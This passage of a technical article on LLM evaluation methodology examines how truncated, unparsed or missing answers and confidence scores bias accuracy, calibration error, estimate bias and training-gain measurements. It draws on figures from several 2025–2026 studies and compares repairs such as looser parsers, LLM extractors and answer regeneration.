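The pilot by Rashid and Kellis was meant to test whether reference problems help, but including one also affected which answers the model finished. The model's answers were truncated 38.6% of the time without a reference problem and between 50% and 53% of the time with one.

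In an invented example with similar truncation rates, a model attempts 100 problems with and without a reference problem. The reference problem makes no difference to what the model could solve with unlimited tokens.

| | Complete | Complete and right | Accuracy on complete answers | Accuracy with truncated answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reference problem | 61 | 50 | 82% | 50% |
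| With a reference problem | 48 | 43 | 90% | 43% |

The reference problem makes the model write more, so it finishes fewer problems, and those it finishes are easier on average. The reference problem appears to raise accuracy by 8 points if we exclude truncated answers, and to lower it by 7 points if we count them as wrong. Both results are wrong as measures of whether reference problems change what the model can solve, but the 7-point drop correctly measures the change in how many right answers a user gets within this token limit, which is often what matters in practice.

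In the main run, Rashid and Kellis largely avoided this issue. Truncation rates were between 30.5% and 31.4% in all three conditions: no reference problem, a misleadingly similar one, and an equivalent problem with its solution. Accuracy was between 67% and 70% in each. With the equivalent problem, the model solved 10 problems that it had failed without a reference problem, but failed 13 that it had solved without one. The misleading problem produced 8 gains and 11 losses. Neither difference is statistically significant.

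A further comparison used only the 127 problems on which the model finished its answer in all three conditions. This comparison is fair because every condition covers the same problems, but accuracy was between 97.6% and 100%, which left almost no room for a reference problem to help. The restriction removed most of the problems that the model had failed, where help could have made a difference. The result on complete answers therefore explains why the study found no benefit, but it isn't separate evidence that reference problems are useless.

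Equal coverage across conditions doesn't always make a comparison fair, because the parser may extract answers from unfinished responses. In another part of the study, language models chose which of ten candidate problems used the same method as a given problem. One model, GLM-5.2, ran out of tokens during its reasoning in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but the parser extracted a choice from them, so coverage as usually defined looked fine. Rashid and Kellis excluded the whole condition, which was sensible because a number from the middle of an unfinished comparison may not be the model's choice.

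The prompt comparison in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* is a milder case. The first prompt listed only the names of the document categories, the second added definitions written for this collection, and the third used general dictionary-style definitions. The study compared the prompts twice, once counting unparsed replies as errors and once excluding every document on which the parser had failed under any prompt. Like the restriction to 127 problems, the second method ensures that every prompt is tested on the same documents.

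| Model | Comparison | Documents removed | Difference, unparsed counted as errors | Difference after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Second prompt minus first | 278 | +6.17 points | +5.80 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | Second prompt minus first | 9 | +5.99 | +5.98 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Second prompt minus first | 876 | +1.28 | +0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | Second prompt minus first | 2,771 | −2.40 | −2.90 |
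| Mistral 7B | Third prompt minus second | 2,771 | +0.51 | +1.20 |

None of the study's 12 comparisons changed sign or lost statistical significance, but some of the smaller differences changed a lot in relative terms. Mistral's gain from the third prompt more than doubled. For Qwen, the second prompt produced a net gain of 491 right answers over all 38,377 documents, but only about 296 remained after the removal of the 2.3% of documents on which the parser had failed under at least one prompt. Those documents therefore accounted for roughly 40% of the gain. The definitions may have helped partly by getting Qwen to name a permitted category more often.

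Missing answers matter more when their share is large relative to the measured effect. The 278 missing documents, 0.7% of the total, are far too few to explain Llama 4 Maverick's gain of about 6 points. Temkit's estimate of how earlier verdicts affect later ones is more sensitive to missing answers, but its worst-case bounds are both below zero, so the effect is negative whatever the unparsed responses contained. Its size could be anywhere from about a sixth of the reported effect to nearly twice that.

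## Confidence scores and numerical estimates that a model states only sometimes

Responses often contain an answer that can be graded but omit a number that should accompany it. The usual example is stated confidence, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers use stated confidence to test whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, but they can do this only for responses that include a confidence score.

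A missing confidence score is in one respect easier to study than a missing answer. The evaluator has already graded every answer, so they can see the selection effect directly by comparing the accuracy of answers with and without a stated confidence.

In a variant of the running example, the parser can read an answer in all 1,000 responses, but the model states its confidence in only 600. As before, 80% of those 600 answers and 30% of the other 400 are right, so the model's overall accuracy is 60%. A study of the model's confidence would cover only the 600 answers, for which accuracy is 80%.

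We can make the same comparison for a real model using results from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks and asked Qwen3-14B each question ten times, requesting an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. They report accuracy over all responses and the product p(1 − p), where p is accuracy on the responses with a readable confidence. We can therefore solve for p and then calculate the accuracy of the remaining responses.

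| Benchmark | Confidence readable | Accuracy, all responses | Accuracy with confidence | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 98.0% | 72.9% | about 74% | about 35% |
| EntityQuestions | 90.3% | 26.7% | about 29% | about 3% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 84.9% | 6.6% | about 7% | about 3% |
| NQ-open | 72.3% | 44.0% | about 47% | about 36% |

For NQ-open, 53% also fits the equation and would put the last figure near 20%. The model was more accurate when it stated a confidence on all four benchmarks, and the same calculation gives the same result for the study's other model, Ministral-3-8B.

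Confidence scores are probably missing for different reasons on different datasets. On EntityQuestions, almost none of the responses without a score were right. This suggests that many were replies such as "I don't know", which Xi and colleagues count as wrong. On NQ-open, a substantial share were right, so the model had often answered the question but left out the score or wrote it in an unreadable form.

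### Requested and volunteered numbers

A confidence score can come from a fixed field that the evaluator asked for, or from a remark the model happened to make while reasoning. These two kinds of score need different parsers and go missing for different reasons.

Xi and colleagues asked for a final line with a fixed marker followed by the answer, a comma and the score. Their parser reads up to three digits after the last marker, because Ministral often writes versions of the final line in its working. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, only 70% of Qwen3-14B's responses had a readable score. Most of the others had the number in curly braces, as in "{95}", apparently because the model copied the braces from the template in the prompt.

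Volunteered confidence numbers are much rarer, appearing in the working of 22.9% of 34,156 responses from Qwen3-14B, in phrases such as "My confidence is around 85%". To find such numbers when preparing training data, Xi and colleagues used a second language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, to list every number from 1 to 100 in the working that described the first model's confidence in its answer. The instructions gave typical phrasings ("I'm X% sure", "give it a X") and excluded years, quantities, statistics and descriptions of the scale itself. They kept a response only if its working contained no confidence number, or exactly one that agreed with the final score, and if a further check then found its tone consistent with that score.

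This filter removed many of Ministral's least certain answers, because those responses tended to be long, switch between answers and contain several conflicting numbers. Xi and colleagues measured the effect using a separate estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. The estimate came from a probe, a small statistical model that reads the language model's internal activations. Only about 19% of responses with a probe score below 20% passed the filter. Ministral's average probe score rose from 0.636 before filtering to 0.672 after it, while Qwen3-14B's barely changed, from 0.722 to 0.723. Accepting volunteered confidence only when the working contains a single clear number could therefore make some models look more certain than they are.

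A confidence figure that a model states in its reasoning is not always a safe substitute for a missing final score. When Qwen3-14B's responses contained both, the two differed by more than 20 points in only 0.5% of cases. After retraining with ConfTuner, which adjusts only the final score, that share rose to 28.0%. In one such case, the response gave "maybe around 60%" in its reasoning and 20 in the final field.

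### Calibration error on a subset

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The standard measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts responses into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

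calibration error = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b, and n is the number of responses in all bins. A score of zero is perfect. The formula needs a confidence for every response, so the evaluator has to leave out responses without one or fill in a value.

Suppose a model states its confidence on 600 of 1,000 answers, and the stated values average 82%. Of those 600 answers, 80% are correct, compared with 30% of the other 400. For simplicity, each group is one bin. If the evaluator leaves out the 400, the calibration error is |82 − 80| = 2 percentage points. If the evaluator instead sets the missing values to 50%, the error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × |50 − 30| = 9.2 points.

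| Treatment of the 400 missing values | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2.0 points |
| Set them to 0% | 13.2 |
| Set them to 30%, their actual accuracy | 1.2 |
| Set them to 50% | 9.2 |
| Set them to 82%, the average stated confidence | 22.0 |
| Set them to 100% | 29.2 |

The model's responses are identical in every row. The 2-point figure is a fair measure only of how far a user can trust the confidence numbers the model does give. It excludes the 400 answers without one, which are the answers a user has most reason to doubt.

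None of the defaults for a missing confidence score is neutral. On a question with ten options, a model with no relevant knowledge should have a confidence of 10%, so a default of 50% is too high. A default of 100% reflects the fact that a user may take an answer with no caveat as certain. It is a reasonable way to penalize missing scores, but the resulting error mostly measures how often the model left out its confidence, and only partly how good its confidence judgments are.

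Setting missing confidence scores to 0% can even make a poorly calibrated model look better. Xi and colleagues calculated Qwen3-14B's calibration error first on only the responses with a score, then on only the questions for which every method they were comparing gave enough scores, and finally on all responses, with missing scores set to zero.

| Benchmark | Responses with a score | Common questions | Missing scores set to 0 |
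|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.8 points | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| EntityQuestions | 52.9 | 53.1 | 49.3 |
| NQ-open | 43.6 | 42.3 | 41.0 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 66.1 | 66.5 | 54.5 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, replacing missing confidence scores with zeros cut the error by nearly 12 points. Almost all the answers without a score were wrong, so a confidence of zero was nearly perfect for them, although the model had never expressed such doubt. Replacing the missing scores with 100% instead would have raised the error to about 71 points. Xi and colleagues recognize that zeros can lower the error, so they rely mainly on the common questions.

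Their main comparison doesn't depend on this choice. They trained a version of the model to state the probe's estimate as its confidence. On NQ-open, this version's error was 12.4 to 16.2 points under the three treatments, compared with 41.0 to 43.6 for the original model. A smaller difference between two methods could easily have reversed, because the zeros raised the trained model's error on this benchmark and lowered the original's.

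Missing confidence scores also cause trouble in a weighted vote, where the model answers the same question several times and each answer counts in proportion to its confidence. Suppose three responses to the pencil question give the right answer, 186, without stating a confidence, and two give 216 with 90% confidence. The answer 216 gets 1.8 votes. If a missing confidence counts as 0% or 50%, 186 gets 0 or 1.5 votes and loses. If it counts as 100%, 186 gets 3 votes and wins.

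The default matters more because stated confidence often contains little information about which answer is right. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence as one of several signals for weighting votes, using five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks. They measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same problem, counting ties as half. Stated confidence scored between 0.44 and 0.61 across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, where chance would give 0.5.

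### A parse rate beside the calibration error

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports the share of confidence values that were readable for each combination of model, benchmark and prompt wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested small open-weight models on five benchmarks, with five wordings each and 500 questions per combination. After each answer, they asked the model in a separate request for the probability that the answer was right.

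With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only one of 500 questions (0.2%) on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A calibration error calculated from one response would be meaningless. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, the same prompt produced three readable responses. With three of the other wordings, the share was between 29% and 100%, depending on the benchmark. A single average for the model would have hidden these failures. Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that it would have come to an unremarkable 60% or 70%.

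They leave a combination out of their calibration results if less than 80% of its confidence values are readable. Up to a fifth of the values can therefore be missing from a combination they keep, but this is too few to overturn their main finding, that models are heavily overconfident on MMLU-Pro. Average stated confidence was at least 60 percentage points above accuracy for each of the five main models. Even if every missing value were 0% and all those answers were correct, average confidence would still exceed accuracy by at least 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 points.

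The threshold works less well for comparing models. Each model's calibration figure on MMLU-Pro averages only the two or three prompt wordings that passed, and these may differ between models. Wording affected the models' behavior considerably in this study, so part of a difference in calibration may come from the prompts.

### Keeping only questions that every model answered

Evaluators can make such comparisons fairer by using only questions for which every model gave a usable response. But these shared questions may be much easier than the full set, as with the 127 mathematics problems that Rashid and Kellis compared across conditions. Their number also falls as the evaluator adds models. If 11 models each fail to give a usable response to a random 5% of questions, only 57% of the questions remain (0.95¹¹). If the models tend to fail on the same questions, more remain, but the hardest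 ones are excluded.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In one set, LifeEval, the model gets a person's sex and current age, and has to estimate their age at death and state its confidence that the estimate is within a given number of years. Eight of the models completed all 808 questions, but OpenAI's o3 completed only 761. All 11 models completed the same 751 questions, and o3 missed 47 of the other 57.

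The study's other sets also shrank during cleaning, by very different amounts:

| Question set | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 1,000 | 995 | 99.5% |
| LifeEval | 808 | 751 | 92.9% |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 2,000 | 1,790 | 89.5% |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 206 | 173 | 84.0% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 3,270 | 2,503 | 76.5% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 230 | 86 | 37.4% |

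The cleaned count for LifeEval equals the number of questions that all models answered, so the other sets may have lost questions that at least one model didn't answer. Duplicates or faulty questions could also explain some of the loss. The largest loss was on LSAT-AR, whose average accuracy of 58.6% was the lowest among the sets where a perfect score was possible. The smallest was on SciQ, where the models did very well.

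In HaluEval, each question comes with a ready-made answer, and the model states its confidence that this answer is correct. Of the 2,000 answers, 1,000 were correct. Cleaning left 1,790 answers, of which 933 (52.12%) were correct, so it removed 67 correct answers and 143 false ones. The loss was not random, but it raised the share of correct answers by only about two points.

These losses matter because Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and often underconfident on easy ones. On average across all tests, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. If the pattern also holds within each test and the lost questions were mostly hard, this 9-point gap probably understates overconfidence on all the original questions.

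Xi and colleagues use a looser rule for their common questions, keeping a question if each method gave a readable score in at least five of its ten responses. For Qwen3-14B, this kept 989 of the 1,000 questions on TriviaQA but only 690 on NQ-open. The methods are then compared on the same questions, but each can still lack scores for up to half of its responses to any question, perhaps those where the model was least sure.

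### Average error for estimates

When the answer is a quantity, such as a population or a price, evaluators usually measure the average distance between the estimates and the true values. Lower error is better, so missing estimates tend to bias this average downward, whereas they bias accuracy upward. If a model gives ranges or no number on hard questions, the average error over parsed numbers is too low.

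Suppose a model answers 100 estimation questions. In 70 responses it gives a single number, and these numbers are off by 15% on average. In the other 30 it gives a range, and the midpoints of the ranges are off by 60% on average. The average error over all 100 questions is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 28.5%, nearly twice the 15% that an evaluator would report after scoring only the single numbers.

Worst-case bounds on average error are often useless, because an estimate can be wrong by any amount. Among 100 estimates, one that is a thousand times too high would outweigh the other 99. The evaluator can instead use a measure with a fixed range, such as the share of estimates within 20% of the true value, and count a missing estimate as a failure.

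Forecasts stated as probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. If a model gives readable forecasts for 600 of 1,000 events and scores 0.10 on those, its score over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.46. Treating each missing forecast as 50% gives 0.16. This default is more natural for yes-or-no events than for exam answers, but it lets a model improve its score by withholding any forecast that would score worse than 0.25.

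### Ranges and the UNKNOWN rule

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested in *Value Leakage* whether a model's values influence its estimates. They asked the model questions such as how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and told it that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether its estimate exceeded a threshold. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was at stake, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on each side about half the time.

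The prompt requested "not a range, just one number", but models don't always comply, so a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each response and extracted the final estimate. It was instructed to return UNKNOWN if the response ended with a range, never arrived at a single number, gave a best guess but continued without committing to it, or was otherwise ambiguous. Betley and colleagues dropped responses marked UNKNOWN from the analysis.

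The rule prevents the extractor from recording an estimate the model didn't state, such as 35 million when a response ends with "somewhere between 20 and 60 million". But it is stricter than necessary, because the analysis depends only on which side of the threshold an estimate is on. A range of 40 to 60 million, for example, is entirely above a threshold of 30 million.

Betley and colleagues measure bias as 2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates on the side that benefits the good cause. If b is the bias among the parsed estimates and u is the share of all responses that were dropped, the bias over all responses lies between (1 − u) × b − u and (1 − u) × b + u. GPT-5.6 had a measured bias of 0.16. If 10% of its responses had been dropped, its bias over all responses could be between 0.04 and 0.24. For the most biased models, at about 0.8, dropping 10% would give a range of 0.62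 to 0.82. The direction of the bias becomes uncertain once u exceeds b/(1 + b), which is 14% for GPT-5.6 and 44% for the most biased models.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a later study that used the same kind of question, also discards ranges and unreadable answers, but it lost far fewer samples this way, typically no more than 2%. If 2% of GPT-5.6's answers were discarded, its bias would be between 0.14 and 0.18. But the later study's samples came from Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode off, and a reasoning model may be more likely to hedge if it reasons that the bet may be an attempt to manipulate it.

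The extractor, Claude, also introduced an error on a question about how many days people spent looking through windows in the year 1800. Its separate instructions for converting durations into days didn't mention that the question had asked for days, so it often rejected bare numbers because their unit seemed ambiguous. The replies that most literally followed the request for "just one number" were therefore the most likely to be dropped. Betley and colleagues discovered this late in the project and don't expect it to affect the results much, which is plausible because it concerns one question out of nine.

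### Replacing missing values with the least favorable one

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to missing estimates. It measures how far a model changes a probability when it learns one new fact. The model sees a short description of a scene and gives the probability, from 0 to 100, of some statement about it. In a separate request, it sees the same scene with an extra sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. Jhang also compared asking for a single probability with asking for five estimates and a weight for each.

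If the parser can't read a response, Jhang asks the model once more, and records the value as missing if the second attempt also fails. The main analysis includes only items that have all the values it requires. Jhang then repeats the analysis with each missing value replaced by 0 or 100, whichever is worse for the conclusion, and counts a result as confirmed only if it still holds.

Asking OLMo-2-7B for five estimates reduced its average movement in the expected direction by 13.7 points. Three of the model's 2,600 responses were missing. The movement for each item is half the difference between two probabilities, so one missing value can change it by at most 50 points. Three missing values can therefore change an average over 240 items by at most about 0.6 points. The reduction remained well above the 5 points that Jhang set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

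This worst-case method has an advantage over a fixed default such as 50, which might favor the conclusion, but it becomes uninformative when many values are missing. Under Jhang's first parsing rule, the software could read only 58% of OLMo-2-7B's first attempts, and replacing the other 42% could have moved the average by tens of points. Jhang revised the rule after looking at the types of formatting failure in a trial run, but not at the probabilities, and the share of readable first attempts rose to 98.9%.

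## Recovering missed answers and the errors this adds

Counting every unparsed response as wrong can greatly understate a model's accuracy. In the running example, it gives 48%, while a careful reader finds 60%.

MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* shows how many answers a parser can miss. The benchmark asks models to locate and measure things in medical images. Its published scores count an answer only if it sits inside a pair of answer tags, so a model that puts the right measurement in a LaTeX box gets no credit. Across 18 models, this parser rejected 23.0% of 43,938 responses about the size of tumors and lesions and 26.2% of 37,080 responses about angles and distances. When a second language model reread the responses, the share with a readable answer rose from 77.0% to 89.7% on the first task and from 73.8% to 90.1% on the second, so more than half of the rejected responses contained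 an answer. For Llama-3.2-11B on the tumor task, the share rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. These figures measure coverage, not accuracy, and some of the recovered measurements were no doubt wrong.

A strict parser can also create a trend. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to sort 200 news articles into four topics after showing it up to eight solved examples. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned articles.

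| Examples shown | Unparsed, original parser | F1, original parser | F1, revised parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

With five examples, the choice of parser changed the score by 0.53. The examples themselves changed the score by at most 0.27, measured with the revised parser. The model also scored lowest with five examples under the original parser, but with two under the revised one.

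The exact size of this error is uncertain, though. The original parser, as published by Dwivedi and Soni, accepts a topic name anywhere in the response, so it would have found "World" in the sentence they give as a typical failure. Either they used a stricter parser than the one they published, or something else changed between the two sets of scores.

### Training gains that are partly gains in format

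Strict parsing distorts a comparison most when only one of the models has learned the expected format. This can easily happen with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. The software that gives the reward also has to parse the answers, so the model learns to write them where a parser can find them. If the original model writes its answers elsewhere, the trained model will score higher even on questions that both answer correctly.

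Lyu (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, New Box* by scoring the same saved responses with several parsers. The table shows the results for 500 ARC-Challenge science questions, which Qwen2.5-7B answered before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Where the parser looks for the answer | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in a LaTeX box (two parsers) | +30.6 points |
| In a box or an explicit statement such as "the answer is B" (Lyu's parser) | +9.8 |
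| In a box, then for a letter elsewhere in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably an overestimate, because Lyu's parser missed some of the original model's answers, such as an option copied onto its own line.

Lyu pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points with parsers copied from public code but 4.0 points with Lyu's parser, so 82% of the apparent gain came from the format. Lyu also had language models read a sample of 2,720 responses without seeing the answer key or which model had written them, and the share based on their readings was 77%.

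These percentages don't apply to published results in general. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose the parsers for each benchmark. The share was only 56% for the parser that also looks for letters in the text. For a 32B model trained with a different method, the share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval from about −19% to 20%. Before training, that model already boxed nearly all its answers when the prompt asked it to.

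Longer training can also bring real improvement. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5B model on mathematics and graded its answers with and without a format requirement. Brief training raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in the required wrapper, but accuracy without that requirement changed much less. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) tested the format explanation directly by training some models with a reward only for correct formatting. These models generally improved less than models trained with the paper's own reward, which favors confident answers.

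In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported a much lower score for the original model than official or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the original model's properly measured accuracy. They list poor parsing among the likely causes, along with unsuitable sampling settings and token limits, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall parsing caused. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) sensibly clarified its prompts and made its parser try several formats in turn, because its original model's answers often didn't match the format the grading software expected.

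### What each repair can recover

Evaluators can recover missed answers by rereading the text the model has already written or by having the model write new text. Only new text can change full-reading accuracy, R, because R describes a fixed set of responses.

| Repair | Can recover | Can't recover | New text from the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser patterns | Answers in formats the evaluator anticipated | Unusual wording, absent answers | None |
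| A second model that extracts the answer | Answers in almost any wording | Absent answers | None |
| A higher token limit | Answers the model had not yet reached | Answers in the wrong format | A longer response |
| Asking the model again | Missed answers and some absent ones | The original hedge or refusal | A new final answer |
| A required format | Most answers that would have been in the wrong format | Answers the model never reaches | A different response, perhaps with less reasoning |

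### Looser patterns and false parses

Looser patterns take little effort to use and can recover many missed answers. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% on MMLU-Pro with a strict pattern and 72.1% with the most successful looser one.

Recovering missed answers also adds false parses, in which the parser returns a number or label that was not the model's final answer. Suppose a response to the pencil question ends with "The shop sold 186 pencils, down from 216 before returns." A parser that takes the last number returns 216, so a right answer is scored as wrong. A false parse can also earn a point by luck, as in Verma's runs, and coverage does not reveal either error.

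Unfinished responses are particularly prone to false parses. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of them ended before the model had completed its reasoning. For R1-Llama, the most successful pattern looked for an option letter near the end of the text. It returned a letter for 92% of the unfinished responses, but only 26.6% of those responses scored as right, about the same as random guessing among four options. Patterns that required a phrase such as "the answer is" returned nothing for 31% to 55% of the unfinished responses from three other models, which avoids some false parses but lowers coverage. Patterns that rely on phrases can also pick the wrong option. If a question asks which statement is not correct, a parser that searches for "is correct" may return an option the model was ruling out.

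In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) give a rough idea of how often looser rules go wrong. They tested models on mathematics problems from Korea's college entrance exam and used GPT-5 to grade the responses. To check GPT-5's grading, they applied simple extraction rules to 95,072 responses to problems with whole-number answers. The rules found an answer in 74.1% of these responses, and the resulting grade differed from GPT-5's in 483 cases.

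| Extraction rule | Responses | Disagreements with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a LaTeX box, or a response that is only a number | 44,982 | 20 (0.04%) |
| Number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line | 25,449 | 463 (1.8%) |

The looser rules caused 96% of the disagreements. According to Park and colleagues, they typically extracted an intermediate number from a long calculation when the final answer appeared clearly elsewhere in the response. The true rate of false parses is probably higher than 1.8%, since replacing one wrong number with another doesn't change the grade. Reasoning models are more exposed to these errors because their responses are longer. The looser rules supplied 46% of the extracted answers with reasoning on and 26% with it off.

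An evaluator can limit extraction errors by trying the strictest rule first and using looser rules only where it finds no answer. An evaluator who records which rule produced each answer can then check the answers from the looser rules by hand.

### A second model as the reader

A language model can recognize an answer in wording that no pattern matches. Molfese and colleagues compared pattern matching and xFinder, a family of small models trained to extract answers, with human readers on responses that contained step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 84.3 for patterns and about 90 for xFinder. Two people reading the same responses agreed with each other at 97.0.

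Most of xFinder's errors came from giving an answer where the human readers had found none. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses that each argued for several options, and the larger xFinder model marked only 10.9% of them as having no valid answer. In another 1,000 responses, the reasoning supported one option but the response ended with a different one, and the same model marked only 1.9% as having no valid answer. The second result counts less against xFinder because many evaluators would accept the option stated at the end.

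An extractor may also answer the question itself. When Molfese and colleagues gave the larger xFinder model deliberately ambiguous responses to ARC questions, it chose an option up to 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those choices were right. Random choices would have been right about a quarter of the time, so the extractor was evidently solving the questions. In the running example, if an extractor supplied answers for all 150 responses that lacked one and got 80% of them right, it would wrongly add 12 percentage points to the model's measured accuracy.

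MedVision has several safeguards against extraction errors. Its extractor, Gemma-4-31B, sees neither the image nor the correct measurement, so it can't measure the image itself or be biased toward the correct number. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer. The software then checks that this sentence appears in the response and takes the digits from the quotation, so the extractor can't introduce a number that the tested model never wrote. If the strict parser has already found an answer, MedVision keeps that answer.

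The quotation rule doesn't prevent every false parse. "12 × 18 = 216" is a quotation from the pencil response, but 216 isn't the answer. Hiding the question is also harder outside image tasks, because an extractor may need it to interpret a bare number. The extractor that Betley and colleagues used needed the question when it rejected estimates without a unit. MedVision partially checks its extractor by running it on every response, including those the strict parser could read, and reporting how often the two agree. It also advises users to keep the extractor's saved output, because a second run can give different results even with identical settings.

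Some evaluators skip extraction and have a model grade the whole response against the answer key, as Park and colleagues did. The reliability of this method depends heavily on the grader. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen-3 14B graded ARC-Challenge responses correctly 99.1% of the time, and the 0.6B version only 50.2%. Larger graders can fail too. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Qwen3-32B's answers to a set of trivia questions scored 3.1% when the same model graded them, 49.5% when Qwen3-14B did and 93.9% when R1-Llama did. Because the grader has the key, it may also credit a response that mentions the right number only in passing.

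### More tokens or another request

Raising the token limit lets truncated responses finish, but it also gives the model more room to work, so the new score is comparable only with scores from other models that had the same limit. Suppose truncation caused all 150 absent answers in the running example, and the model got 45 of them right when allowed to continue. Accuracy could then reach 64.5%, compared with the 60% that a careful reader finds in the original responses, and each figure would be correct for its token limit.

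*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* proposes Answer Regeneration, which asks the model for its answer again. The software turns reasoning mode off and sends the model the original question and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:". On multiple-choice questions, the software then takes the option the model gives the highest probability. For five reasoning models on MMLU, this raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction pattern for each model.

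The method ranked Qwen3-32B above Qwen3-14B, reversing the order that the patterns had produced. This is weak evidence for the method because it assumes that the larger model is better. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's human labelers, who examined 300 cases where the two methods disagreed. Their readings matched the regenerated answer much more often than the extracted one.

Answer Regeneration also produces an answer when the reasoning never reached one. Counting that answer may be a fair measure of what the model can do with a second request, but not of the first response, since a user who saw only that response would not have received the answer. The paper acknowledges that a regenerated answer can also differ from one the model had already stated. It is therefore safer to use the method only on unparsed responses and to report the result separately.

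The paper recommends using the model under test for the second request as well as the first. With R1-Llama's reasoning, accuracy was 68.8% when R1-Llama regenerated the answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B scores 72.2% on this benchmark without any reasoning, so it may well have answered some of the questions itself. However, three very small models gave results within about a point of R1-Llama's own.

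### Required formats

Evaluators can prevent many parsing failures by telling the model how to present its answer. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the instruction still lets the model reason.

Molfese and colleagues found that models of 1B to 8B parameters were on average 1.7 points less accurate when the prompt required a fixed answer format than when they could respond freely. The difference was 2.5 points in science and mathematics. Agreement between the patterns and human readers was much higher with the fixed format, at 97.9.

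Accuracy can fall sharply if the prompt rules out any working. Park and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 6.5% when told to give only the final answer, with responses averaging five tokens. When simply asked to solve the problem, it scored 54.6% and used about 3,700 tokens. A model that reasons regardless of the prompt may lose nothing. GPT-OSS-120B still averaged about 1,800 tokens when told to give only the answer, and it scored 74.9%, compared with 67.6% when free to show its work. The sensible instruction for most models is to reason first and then put the answer on a final line, as the prompt for the pencil question does.

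Software can also enforce a format by allowing only tokens that fit a template, such as a field that accepts only digits, so that every completed response is readable. However, a model that would have written "between 180 and 190" or "I don't know" now has to give a single number, and the evaluator can't tell that number from a real answer. Evaluators can therefore learn little from this full coverage about how often the model had settled on an answer.

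### The running example after recovery

Suppose a better parser reads all 250 missed answers in the running example correctly and returns nothing for the 150 responses without an answer. The figures then change just as they did with the new prompt considered earlier: C rises from 60% to 85%, A rises from 48% to 60%, and Q falls from 80% to 70.6%. The fall reveals that the original parser had been reading the model's better answers. An evaluator can calculate how good the recovered ones are from the changes in A and C:

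accuracy of recovered answers = (A₂ − A₁) / (C₂ − C₁) = (0.60 − 0.48) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 48%

A now equals R, because every response that is still unparsed contains no answer. Q remains 10.6 points too high for the same reason.

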